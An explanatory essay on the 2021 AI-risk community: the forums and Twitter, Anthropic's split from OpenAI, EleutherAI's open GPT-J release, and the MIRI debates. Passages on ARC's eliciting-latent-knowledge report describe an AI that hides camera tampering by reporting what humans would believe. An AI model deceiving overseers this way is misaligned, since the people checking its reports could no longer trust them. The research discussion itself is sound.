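# AI risk on Twitter in 2021: Anthropic, EleutherAI, GitHub Copilot and the alignment community

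## Who was discussing AI risk on Twitter in 2021, and how fast was the community growing?

AI risk is the danger that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and the field that researches how to do it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that opened in 2021, explains roughly that machine-learning systems can behave as though they had goals, that their makers struggle to understand or control those goals, and that a powerful system that tried to manipulate or deceive people could do a great deal of harm. The few people who took this risk seriously in 2021 did much of their arguing online. Three events that year gave them something concrete to argue about: former OpenAI staff founded a rival company, Anthropic; a volunteer collective, EleutherAI, released language models that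 anyone could download for free; and GitHub launched Copilot, a programming assistant that ran on a language model.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system that learns to predict text from the text around it. A large language model does this with a neural network and a great deal of text. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until the predictions improve. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and alter it. A developer can publish the weights for anyone to download (an open release), or keep them and let customers use the model through the developer's own servers (API access), where the developer can monitor use and withdraw the service. OpenAI chose API access for GPT-3, its 2020 model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about five hundred times as many as BERT,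 a Google model that the paper dates to 2019.

Size mattered because of scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's prediction error falls as its size, its training data and the computation used to train it grow. A scaling law can be used to predict the error, but not which abilities will come with a lower error. Rohin Shah, who wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter (2022), gave the example of few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a new task from a handful of examples, which came with the increase in size from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If more hardware could produce abilities like that, perhaps no new idea was needed to get from the models of 2020 to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. Dangerous AI might then be closer than people had assumed.

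AI researchers disagreed about what GPT-3 implied for AGI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had left OpenAI in January 2021, argued that GPT-3 was already AGI technology in essence and that steady scaling would lead to AGI over decades, according to a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a debate that September with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky said that systems like GPT-3 generalised more widely, from a simpler design, than even he had once argued they should. He still suspected that adding more layers would not be enough to reach AGI. Ngo found some comfort in GPT-3 because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being much of an agent.

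### Where people wrote

The longest pieces appeared on LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, a curated site for technical research with links to LessWrong. The Alignment Forum's founders announced a beta on 10 July 2018 and launched the full site on 29 October, according to an entry on the EA Forum (2020), the effective altruism movement's discussion site. They wrote that two decades earlier they might have worked on a conference or a journal, but that an online forum now offered faster and more thorough peer review.

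LessWrong's 2021 archive includes high-scoring posts about AI by Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra, John Wentworth, Andrew Critch, Zvi Mowshowitz, Christiano and Yudkowsky. Other high-scoring posts that year were about long Covid, lockdown and the best software for every need, so a count of LessWrong readers would badly overstate the number of people working on alignment.

People used Discord, a chat service, for building things and unpolished talk, and Twitter for announcements, links and quick disputes. EleutherAI organised its model-building on a Discord server, and MIRI opened Discord channels for its debates. The EA Forum's *Twitter* page, which collects posts about the service, gives some idea of what people wanted from Twitter in 2021. In June Nathan Young wrote about bots that would tweet job openings. In July another user announced a bot that tweeted the forum's current top posts, and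 in August Ben West looked at which accounts the winners of intellectual prizes follow. All three treated Twitter as a way to spread or find material worked out elsewhere.

The Ngo–Yudkowsky debate is an example of how widely a text could spread. The two men wrote it on Discord in September, and participants added running summaries in Google Docs. MIRI's staff then posted the transcript on MIRI's own blog, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, with an audio version. Shah summarized it for his newsletter in January 2022, and Robert Miles read the newsletter aloud as a podcast. Yudkowsky, who saw a risk in this kind of spread, wrote in a note of 6 November that summaries are probably a major way for such a sprawling dialogue to reach people, and asked them to report what he had replied to Ngo rather than announce his "main idea".

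Evidence of who was discussing AI risk in 2021 is much weaker for Twitter than for the forums. A forum post keeps its date, score and comments in one place, while a tweet disappears if its author deletes it or closes the account, and is easily separated from the replies that gave it context. The people named above were certainly writing on LessWrong in 2021, but it would be a guess to say that they also led the conversation on Twitter, in the same proportions.

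### How fast the field grew

The best figures come from Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*. They collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from the preprint server arXiv. They also included 1,326 pieces from blogs and personal websites, 420 newsletter summaries, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, 582 wiki entries, 372 manuscripts from outside arXiv and 23 books. They gathered some 28,000 LessWrong posts as well, but only as a baseline.

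Kirchner and colleagues measured growth using only the Alignment Forum and arXiv, where output rose from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. Some of that rise is surely due to a change in where people published. The Alignment Forum did not exist until 2018, so writing that would once have gone on a personal blog began to show up in the count. The number of articles also doesn't measure the number of people, since most authors had written fewer than five pieces while six had written more than 60 each. Stuart Armstrong's totals in four of the study's five subject areas add up to 239. A newcomer to the Alignment Forum in 2021 was reading a few very productive people and many others who had posted once or twice.

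In the data Kirchner and colleagues collected, the number of arXiv papers dropped sharply after 2019, while the number of forum posts kept rising. They suspected they had probably missed recent papers, because they had built their collection by manually extending a list someone else compiled in 2020. To check, they trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the other papers that alignment papers cite, and ran it on arXiv's artificial intelligence section. With the papers it identified, the arXiv count rose as fast as the forum count.

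This is a reasonable explanation, though the corrected curve is weaker evidence than the forum count. The classifier scored 0.75 on test data, which means it would rank an alignment paper above a merely cited one about three times in four, compared with half the time by chance. Kirchner and colleagues also chose the cut-off partly by looking at individual papers. The direction of the trend is believable, but the exact number of papers in any year is not reliable.

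The dataset contains no tweets, and growth in research articles is weak evidence of how many people were reading or arguing about AI risk on Twitter. The Twitter audience could have grown faster or more slowly than the field.

### A new research centre and a long debate

Christiano announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on LessWrong on 26 April 2021. He was at first its only researcher, and *ARC is hiring!* still listed only two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, in early 2022. ARC published its first technical report as a Google document on 14 December 2021. The accompanying notice, *ARC's first technical report*, invited questions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, including basic or confused ones.

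*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and picks a sequence whose predicted picture looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief swap in a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture looks just as good. To predict that picture correctly, the AI's prediction model must have registered the tampering somewhere, so the problem is to train the AI to report what it has registered. The obvious method is to train it on easy cases, where people know the right answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully on hard ones. But training on easy cases cannot distinguish a system that reports what is really in the vault from one that reports what a human viewer would believe, because their answers differ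 only when the picture is misleading.

The report is a thought experiment, and Christiano and colleagues were open about its simplifications. They hoped to be well on the way to solving the problem by the end of 2022, or at least to understand why it is so difficult. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* said that its researchers could describe a failure case for every training method they had thought of, and that such cases might or might not come up in practice. The prizes ran from $5,000 to $50,000. Shah recommended the contest to people with little background, who he thought could get up to speed in tens of hours, so the prizes were also a way into the field.

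The debates that MIRI hosted began on 5 September. Yudkowsky held that once AGI exists, a few developers will have perhaps three months to two years before too many others can build it too. He argued that somebody must use an AGI in that time to do something drastic that stops anyone from destroying the world. This would require a system that forecasts consequences, finds obstacles and plans around them, and he thought that selecting systems for impressive results would not give developers control over what those plans aim at. Ngo proposed a less frightening route, which was to build AI that is good at alignment research but has no long-term plans of its own in the world, and let it help with the rest. Yudkowsky replied that any AI good enough at alignment research to matter would already be dangerous. He said that hoping to separate the two abilities was like hoping to build a system that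 drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones.

Ngo also suggested systems that state plans without carrying them out. Yudkowsky answered that a plan people do not understand can kill them whoever carries it out. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that this kind of planning is the frightening part, but he was more optimistic. A plan that humans must execute has to be complicated enough to fool them before it can cause extinction, so the precaution adds some safety margin even if it solves nothing permanently. Shah wished the two had spent more time on whether safe AI could do useful alignment research, and he was right that much of the disagreement depends on that question. Ngo and Yudkowsky had no experiments to cite and were comparing intuitions about which abilities come together.

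Christiano took over from Ngo on 14 September to argue with Yudkowsky about the speed of AI progress. Christiano expected gradual and fairly predictable progress, while Yudkowsky expected AGI to arrive by surprise and become world-changing very quickly. Shah's summary includes OpenAI's programming model, Codex, as one illustration of the gradual view. A poor coding assistant comes first, then people put effort into it and it improves fairly smoothly.

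### Whether to be on Twitter at all

On 15 June 2020, Ryan Carey posted *Longtermism ⋂ Twitter* on the EA Forum, suggesting that longtermists might be underrating Twitter. Longtermists believe that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority, and they overlapped with the people worried about AI risk but were not the same group. Carey (2020) argued that Twitter keeps discussion concise and lets people exchange ideas with readers outside the movement. He also listed drawbacks, which were that the site is addictive, favours political and emotional posts, is poorly indexed and offers too little criticism from within the group. He thought the trend towards Twitter was mostly fine.

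Several of the people who replied had concerns about using Twitter for these discussions. The most serious worry was about pile-ons. One commenter argued that anyone who dislikes an idea can repost it with a hostile misreading, which may then shape how outsiders see longtermism for a long time. A code of conduct does not help much, because the person who misreads the idea has not agreed to it. Another commenter had to block Twitter on every device to get any work done, and felt shut out as good discussions moved there. A third thought that Twitter often brings out the worst in people and conversations, and wanted serious conversations kept elsewhere.

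One commenter, however, found it easier to join in on Twitter than on the EA Forum, where most comments were so long that a quick remark felt out of place. Others pointed to the economists on Twitter as proof that a group can keep decent norms there. These are impressions from people who chose to write on a forum, and people who were happy on Twitter had less reason to post there. Still, the complaints about indexing and lost access are hard to answer, because better norms would not fix either problem.

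Some later evidence bears on the worry about bad thinking. In *Observations from tracking Twitter*, Jason Wei, an AI researcher at Google and then OpenAI, describes logging 83 of his own tweets. He had 378 followers on 20 February 2022 and about 23,600 on 7 May 2023. The ten tweets that gained him the most followers brought in 8,100 within a day of posting, and the top one announced that he was joining OpenAI. A tweet of Chinese proverbs about AI got 2,200 likes but only 289 new followers. By the end he was spending idle moments composing jokes that might do well, and he stopped tracking his tweets. These figures cover one account, about AI research in general, over a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT, so they don't show how the AI risk conversation grew in 2021. But Wei had set out to communicate research and his attention still drifted towards likes, which is roughly what the sceptics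 had feared.

### The researchers who put present harms first

Another group was criticising large language models in 2021, for different reasons. Bender and colleagues presented their paper at a conference on fairness and accountability in March, but the dispute over it had begun earlier. Emily Bender's page of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, lists articles from 3 and 4 December 2020. According to Science for the People's article, also titled *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired Timnit Gebru, co-director of its ethics team, after she refused to take her name off the paper. Google maintained that she had resigned. It later dismissed Margaret Mitchell as well. A contributor to Startwords recalls that the two women then faced a great deal of harassment and defamation online, so people had reason to fear pile-ons.

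The paper begins with the environmental harm of training large models. One training procedure it cites emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The people harmed are often not the people who benefit. Bender and colleagues ask whether it is fair for residents of the Maldives, which is threatened by rising seas, to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody is building similar ones for their language, Dhivehi.

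Bender and colleagues also warn that text from the internet over-represents young people and rich countries, and that models trained on it pick up stereotypes and abuse. If developers collect more text than they can document, nobody can find out what went wrong, so the paper recommends collecting only as much as the budget allows them to document. It also describes harms that can happen without any future breakthrough, such as the use of models to produce cheap text for extremist recruitment, and the arrest of a Palestinian man after a machine translation error.

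The title comes from Bender and colleagues' claim that a language model learns only the form of language and stitches likely sequences together without reference to what they mean, so readers supply the meaning themselves. This is their main disagreement with the alignment researchers. The diamond-vault problem assumes a model that knows things its users do not, whereas Bender and colleagues thought that understanding in language models was an illusion, and that chasing test scores with bigger models might be a dead end. Similar models have since become far more capable than that would suggest. But the paper's points about cost, documentation and bias do not depend on these claims, since a model can reproduce the prejudices in its training data whether or not it understands them.

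## Why did OpenAI staff leave to found Anthropic, and how was it received?

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and helped direct the company's research. He and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. The notice was friendly, and neither Amodei nor Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mentioned a disagreement. Altman looked forward to a collaborative relationship "for years to come", and Amodei had told his co-workers that they all shared the goal of safe AGI.

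### From the departures to the launch

The LessWrong post *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* asked whether anyone knew what the new project was. Commenters instead compiled a list of people who were leaving, using tweets, second-hand reports and LinkedIn profiles. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, and Chris Olah, who led its interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a trained model), had announced on Twitter that they were leaving too. The thread mentions both announcements but doesn't quote them, so it doesn't show what reasons they gave. Other names followed over the next weeks, including Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3, and Dario's sister Daniela, OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy.

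Commenters in the thread mostly worried about what would be left at OpenAI. One took the departures as a sign that OpenAI was worse for AI risk than they had thought, and was waiting to see what Paul Christiano's team would do. Christiano, who would soon start the Alignment Research Center, then announced that he had left too. Another wondered what alignment research OpenAI still had, and learned that Jan Leike had just joined to lead it.

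Daniela Amodei ended the guessing on 28 May 2021 with a tweet, *Excited to announce what we’ve been working on this year*, which introduced Anthropic as an AI safety and research company and invited applications from people who wanted to combine safety research with scaling up models. Anthropic (2021) announced $124 million in funding the same day, with Dario as chief executive and Daniela as president. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. The other named investors were James McClave, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google. Tallinn has pointed out that the $500 million from FTX, the crypto exchange Sam Bankman-Fried founded, came later and bought non-voting shares, though people sometimes include Bankman-Fried in this round.

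Sources differ on how many people founded Anthropic. Daniela Amodei later said seven people moved over together from OpenAI, and Fortune still counted seven cofounders in October 2026. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counts staff who had come from OpenAI by June 2021, a group made up of the two Amodeis and at least nine others. Some of these staff had left OpenAI only in January or February. The article's list omits Olah, so eleven was probably too low even as a count of staff.

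AI Business was more sceptical than most about Anthropic's legal form. It had registered in Delaware as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that declares a public purpose. Anthropic had to tell its stockholders every other year that it was serving that purpose, but nobody would audit the claim.

Most of the evidence for a hopeful reception comes from what people did and what they recalled years later. An employee who joined in 2021 recalls thinking that Anthropic was an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well for humanity. Tallinn invested, though he says he hesitated because his money might look like an endorsement. He talked it over with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong writer, turned down a chance to invest because he didn't want to signal approval of plans he thought would increase the risk.

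### The plan

Anthropic intended to train large language models and do safety research on them. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (March 2022), Dario said a newly trained large model is infrastructure, like a computing cluster, and that what researchers do with it takes it in a safe or an unsafe direction. Daniela described research on capabilities (what a model can do) as a central pillar, with safety research wound around it like a helix.

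The Amodeis argued that the models had to be large because some problems appear only at scale, and because specific abilities can arrive abruptly even while prediction error falls smoothly. Dario's example was adding two three-digit numbers. A model with five billion parameters always got the sum wrong, and one with a hundred billion got it right 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Dangerous abilities might arrive just as suddenly in later models, and he wanted to study such jumps while they were still harmless. Daniela's example was false answers. If a user keeps asking a question that a small model cannot answer, its replies tend to become incoherent, whereas a larger model may repeat a plausible falsehood and defend it. She did not think the model intended to deceive anyone.

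Dario also wanted several safety methods whose failures did not overlap, so the company worked simultaneously on interpretability, human feedback and deliberate attempts to make models misbehave. If two methods each catch 90 per cent of bad outputs, only 1 per cent get past both when their failures are unrelated, but 10 per cent do when both miss the same cases.

Anthropic's first papers, in December 2021, followed the plan fairly closely. One set the aim of a "helpful, honest and harmless" assistant and tested simple ways of moving language models towards it, such as a well-chosen prompt or training on human preferences. The other analysed transformers (the type of neural network behind GPT-3) with at most two layers, to work out what each part computes. These models were tiny for the time, which shows that some useful safety research did not need a frontier model. Dario made the same point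 in the interview, and thought universities could do part of the interpretability work.

The interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked how all this fitted with a race towards more powerful AI. Dario called it a balance: Anthropic needed large models for its research, but he thought "we shouldn't be racing ahead" by building models far bigger than anyone else's or stirring up excitement about them. He thought the company should work on models "reasonably close to state of the art" and set a good example. Daniela put more weight on outside rules. At Stripe, a payments company, she had been painfully aware of the checks on a small financial firm. She was amazed that AI had so few, and said that a lab wanting to avoid a race had no clear guidelines to follow.

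Their answer left access to the most capable models with a few companies, whereas EleutherAI wanted outside researchers to have the weights.

### Competing accounts of the split

In *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, published in the Financial Times on the day Anthropic launched, Waters and Kruppa (2021) traced the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in it, when research and commercial interests came into conflict. The founders gave a milder account in 2022. They said they had been making a "focused research bet" on scaling and safety together inside a larger organisation, and eventually decided they wanted an organisation that did nothing else.

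In June 2026, Dario Amodei was blunter in Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), where he attributed his exit to distrust and dishonesty. He saw no point in arguing with people he did not trust and whose vision he did not share, and thought it better for each side to do things its own way.

Kevin Roose later interviewed more than 150 people for an account in *The Atlantic* that September, which Long Yue summarised in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂*. By that account, OpenAI leaders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever came up with a plan in 2017 to raise money by auctioning rights to future AGI among governments. In an email that December, Amodei objected that this would worsen an arms race. OpenAI told *The Atlantic* that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Later quarrels were about smaller things,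 such as the list of customers approved to test GPT-3. Amodei asked Altman for it, and said he afterwards found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned.

Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, found plenty of evidence that the founders really thought OpenAI was too careless about safety, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach*. She also found personal slights and power struggles, especially between Amodei and Brockman.

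These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. People who left because they distrusted their chief executive would still have good reason to talk about a focused research bet while recruiting, and a commercial deal could turn existing distrust into a decision to leave. The later accounts have their own bias, though, because Anthropic now competes directly with OpenAI and benefits commercially from a story in which its founders left on principle. Hagey's article, republished by To Vima, reports that Anthropic's internal name for its brand strategy is the "healthy alternative".

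Anthropic's founders disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about who could be trusted to run a project that built ever-larger models, and about how far commercial pressure should shape it. Little in the record suggests that they left because OpenAI was making its models too large. They had done much of the scaling themselves and meant to continue.

### Did OpenAI's safety staff leave as a body?

When the split happened, a seven-person group called the Reflection team did most of OpenAI's alignment work, apart from interpretability. According to a 2022 count, four of the seven were still at OpenAI and none was at Anthropic. This contradicts a popular version of the story, in which OpenAI's safety team left to form Anthropic.

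The reply to this count was that it is accurate but misleading. Many people at OpenAI cared about safety without belonging to that team. Dario Amodei had led safety work before his promotion, and Daniela Amodei oversaw the safety and policy teams. Olah ran interpretability, which the count leaves out. Tom Henighan, who also went to Anthropic, had done technical safety research outside the Reflection team. The team had also lost its leader, since Christiano was one of the three who had left. However, OpenAI had hired Leike and Richard Ngo by then.

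OpenAI lost several senior people who cared about safety but kept more than half of the staff whose formal job was alignment. The popular version is therefore wrong about the alignment team, though roughly right about the wider group of people concerned with safety. Part of the reply relies on LinkedIn profiles, which are poor evidence of how much anyone contributed and don't show why they left.

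### Did a safety-focused lab speed up the race?

A company founded out of concern for safety still has to hire engineers, raise money and train competitive models, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the two companies' rivalry.

Critics on LessWrong and the EA Forum made the case at length in 2025. One began with the founders' years at OpenAI, where several of them wrote the January 2020 paper on scaling laws, then built GPT-3 and published how they had done it. By this account, Google's leaders were slow to invest heavily in language models until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The critic guessed that OpenAI had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle had removed most of the obstacles.

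That may be right, but most of it is a criticism of OpenAI, where the same people could have kept scaling if they had stayed. To show that founding Anthropic made things worse, the critics need evidence that a second leading lab sped up AI development. Their best evidence for this concerns what Anthropic released and what it had led people to expect.

Moskovitz reportedly believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen got a similar impression from a conversation with Dario Amodei in October 2022, that Anthropic would build leading models for research but release only second-best ones. For a while the company acted that way. It trained the first version of Claude, its language model, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, so OpenAI set off the boom with ChatGPT. Then in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company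 said advanced the frontier. Some employees have said that holding back was a priority in the early years but never a commitment. Amodei's words in the 2022 interview are a statement of intent rather than a promise. But anyone who heard them would have expected Anthropic to stay slightly behind the leaders, which it no longer does.

Anthropic explained its own reasoning in 2023. It argued that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. The company accepted that safety research could speed up the spread of dangerous technology, and said it must try hard to avoid that. But it also argued that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the ones that mattered.

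A defender on LessWrong also argued that if everyone who worries about AI risk refuses to join a leading lab, the main effect is that the labs employ fewer people who worry, and any slowdown is secondary and smaller. How convincing this is depends on how much a few months' delay is worth and whether worried employees can change what their company does. People who think alignment will take decades of unhurried work will want the delay, while those who expect to solve it by experimenting on advanced models will want people who worry about the risk working at the labs.

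Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic, has answered the critics. He says well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so without him Anthropic would have taken venture capital from the start, perhaps at a better valuation. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He gives more when he is richer, and he expects to be richer if AI advances fast, when safety work would most need the money.

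He grants that the criticism is fair if an investor should choose as though deciding for everyone who reasons the same way, since a thousand people who each think their own money makes no difference can make a large difference together. He also thinks sympathetic investors may have helped the company recruit at first, though he is unsure. He believes the founders did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to dominate their early strategy. If so, his money mattered more than the rest of his argument implies, because it let Anthropic start with less pressure to make a profit.

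### The dispute in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it requires of itself as its models become more capable. The new version dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if it could not show that the risks were under control. The same month, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reported that Amodei had admitted the company struggles to balance safety with profits.

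The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised a public statement against Anthropic on 18 November, the day before the company's shares were due to start trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first", and concludes that the company "is not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the center's charges, including that Anthropic dropped commitments and lobbied to weaken safety bills. The signatories, who disagree about nearly everything else, include Soares, now MIRI's president, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Because their views differ so much, the statement is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but weak evidence for any particular remedy.

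Amodei had answered many of the same charges in October in a public reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced. He wrote that his strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which one company shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard for others. He now thought this worked far better when that company was at the frontier. As proof of good faith, he listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons and support for California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular. He admitted some mistakes and defended the new scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the sacrifices were substantial, but thought that in several cases other considerations had compelled the company to make them.

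The reply does not remove the main difficulty, which is that a promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive and competitors carry on. Flexibility in that situation means being free not to pause. In an essay that autumn, Amodei also argued that the industry must pace the frontier. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, explaining why those ideas were missing from the bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Cimino wrote that the ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether it could turn them into policy language.

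## Should EleutherAI have released GPT-Neo and GPT-J?

EleutherAI began as a joke. Connor Leahy, who had already tried to copy OpenAI's GPT-2, told VentureBeat that in the summer of 2020 he suggested on a machine-learning Discord server that somebody should copy GPT-3. Another member replied that they should actually do it. In July, Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black opened their own server, which they soon renamed EleutherAI after the Greek word for liberty. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, recall that the early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

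OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so the volunteers assembled their own. They called it the Pile and published a paper about it on New Year's Day 2021. The dataset combined 22 sources into about 825 gigabytes of text, including medical and scientific papers, legal documents, computer code, Wikipedia, books, film subtitles and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron.

Two companies supplied the computing. Leahy still had free access to Google's AI chips, called TPUs, through a research programme he had used for his GPT-2 project. The group calculated that the TPUs would need more than two years to train a model the size of GPT-3. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computers, then offered graphics chips. Neither side paid the other. In return for the chips, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave prominently, make a smaller version of the finished model and publish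 the weights.

A worldwide chip shortage delayed the CoreWeave project, so EleutherAI trained its 2021 models on Google's chips. It released the two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on 21 March, after they had sat on members' hard drives for months. In its first-anniversary retrospective, EleutherAI (2021) admitted that it hadn't expected people to care much about such small models. It released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in June.

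Jack Clark, who had just helped launch Anthropic, was puzzled by Google's part in this. In his newsletter, *Import AI 253*, Clark (2021) asked whether Google wanted language models to spread across the open internet, since it was supplying chips for these copies without really acknowledging it. He suggested he might not agree with all of EleutherAI's arguments, but he was glad he could at least read them.

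### How far GPT-J was from GPT-3

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a model of this kind is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B* information page lists 402 billion training tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, training the 6-billion-parameter model took about 1.4 × 10²² operations. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, took about 3.2 × 10²³, or roughly 22 times as many. GPT-J was about as good as the GPT-3 version of similar size and as Curie, one of the models that OpenAI offered through its API, but it was generally well behind the full GPT-3.

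Mathematics was an exception. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, the 2022 paper on EleutherAI's next model, Black, Biderman and colleagues reported that GPT-J matched the full GPT-3 on a test of competition mathematics. They thought the technical text in the Pile was the reason. Both models did badly, but the result shows that releasing even a small imitation of GPT-3 could add something to what was already available.

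### Does safety research need the weights?

EleutherAI defended its plans in a blog post by Leahy, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*. Leahy thought that the first AI to transform the world might be little more than a scaled-up GPT-3. Like Anthropic's founders, he argued that safety researchers needed large models to study, and he added that interpretability researchers needed the weights themselves. Since GPT-3 had been around for a year without taking over the world, Leahy concluded that models of its size were not "world-endingly dangerous" and that people should study them before the dangerous ones arrived.

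Leo Gao's *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* (2021) probably gives a better reason for wanting to look inside a model. Gao posted it on LessWrong on 2 June, and a moderator added it to the Alignment Forum. He argued that two models could write identical encyclopedia articles even if one had learned only which words go together and the other had learned something about the people and things the articles describe. Nobody could tell the models apart by reading the articles, but the first would be more likely to fail once the world changed.

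Gao also expected models to learn spelling, grammar and trivia long before they could reason well, because those do more to reduce prediction error. A model might therefore look unimpressive until it had learned the easy things, then improve at reasoning with little warning. He hoped researchers could find a usable representation of human values inside a large model, and gave this about a 10 per cent chance of working. He called these views intuitions, but they explain why a group that feared advanced AI wanted to build language models.

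One objection is that large labs could do this research themselves, as Anthropic was planning to. Black and colleagues answered that the labs employed far fewer people on alignment than on capabilities, and that some research requires changing the weights or training the model further. That is a good answer as long as outsiders do the research.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment research was harder to answer. In an online chat in September 2021, which MIRI published that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he described most alignment work as fake, pointless or predictable. He respected Chris Olah's interpretability research but expected it to achieve "far too little" and "far too late". If he was right, giving more researchers access to model weights would mostly produce more papers that didn't help with alignment.

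Leahy's safety argument is also weaker on misuse. A year of experience with GPT-3 was decent evidence that a smaller model would not take over the world, but because OpenAI had kept GPT-3 behind an API, it was much weaker evidence about how people would misuse an openly released model.

### Had OpenAI already done the damage?

Leahy claimed that OpenAI did more than 99 per cent of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, which showed everyone that a simple design worked if you made it big enough. He listed six other large models and cited OpenAI's own estimate that its lead over anyone copying it was at most about six months. If volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, he wrote, "then just about anyone can".

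But the models on his list came from companies and institutes with a great deal of money. EleutherAI had Google's chips, and even then it had used less than a twentieth of GPT-3's computation. Several other well-funded groups did build a GPT-3, but releasing one could still matter to people who couldn't build their own.

A short exchange on Twitter shows how much difference the release made, and it is a very good objection to "just about anyone can". InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* reports that someone asked what hardware the model needed. Aran Komatsuzaki, who had announced the release, replied that anything with a bit more than 12 gigabytes of memory would do in principle. (Six billion parameters at two bytes each take up 12 gigabytes.) Training GPT-J had taken about five weeks on a large cluster of Google's chips, but some gaming computers could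 now run it. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on text of your choice, needed more hardware than that, but only about a thirty-second of the cluster.

Leahy's partial answer was that the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors would do over 99 per cent of the damage, and that nobody could keep the technology from them anyway. He gave no evidence for these figures. They may be roughly right for state propaganda but are much less plausible for fraud or harassment, where many people can each do a little harm.

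Yudkowsky worried instead about how much time the world had left before AGI. He described this time as a common resource that researchers use up for the sake of their careers. In his view, announcing a result uses some of it, and publishing the method, then the code, and finally the model uses more at each step. He was talking about AI labs in general and did not mention EleutherAI, but he said he could not see how the world would survive once AGI reached "home hobbyists", among others.

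This objection is weaker than it looks when applied to GPT-J. The leading labs already had better models, so they had little to learn from a small copy of a year-old one. Yudkowsky also doubted that GPT-3's design would scale to AGI, and expected AGI to look more like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. A later set of case studies of nine models similar to GPT-3 concluded that the open releases had probably done little to speed up the development of newer and more advanced models. Its figures are one researcher's estimates, but its reasoning is sensible. The leading labs were short of computing power and skilled people, and a copy of someone else's weights would not have given them either.

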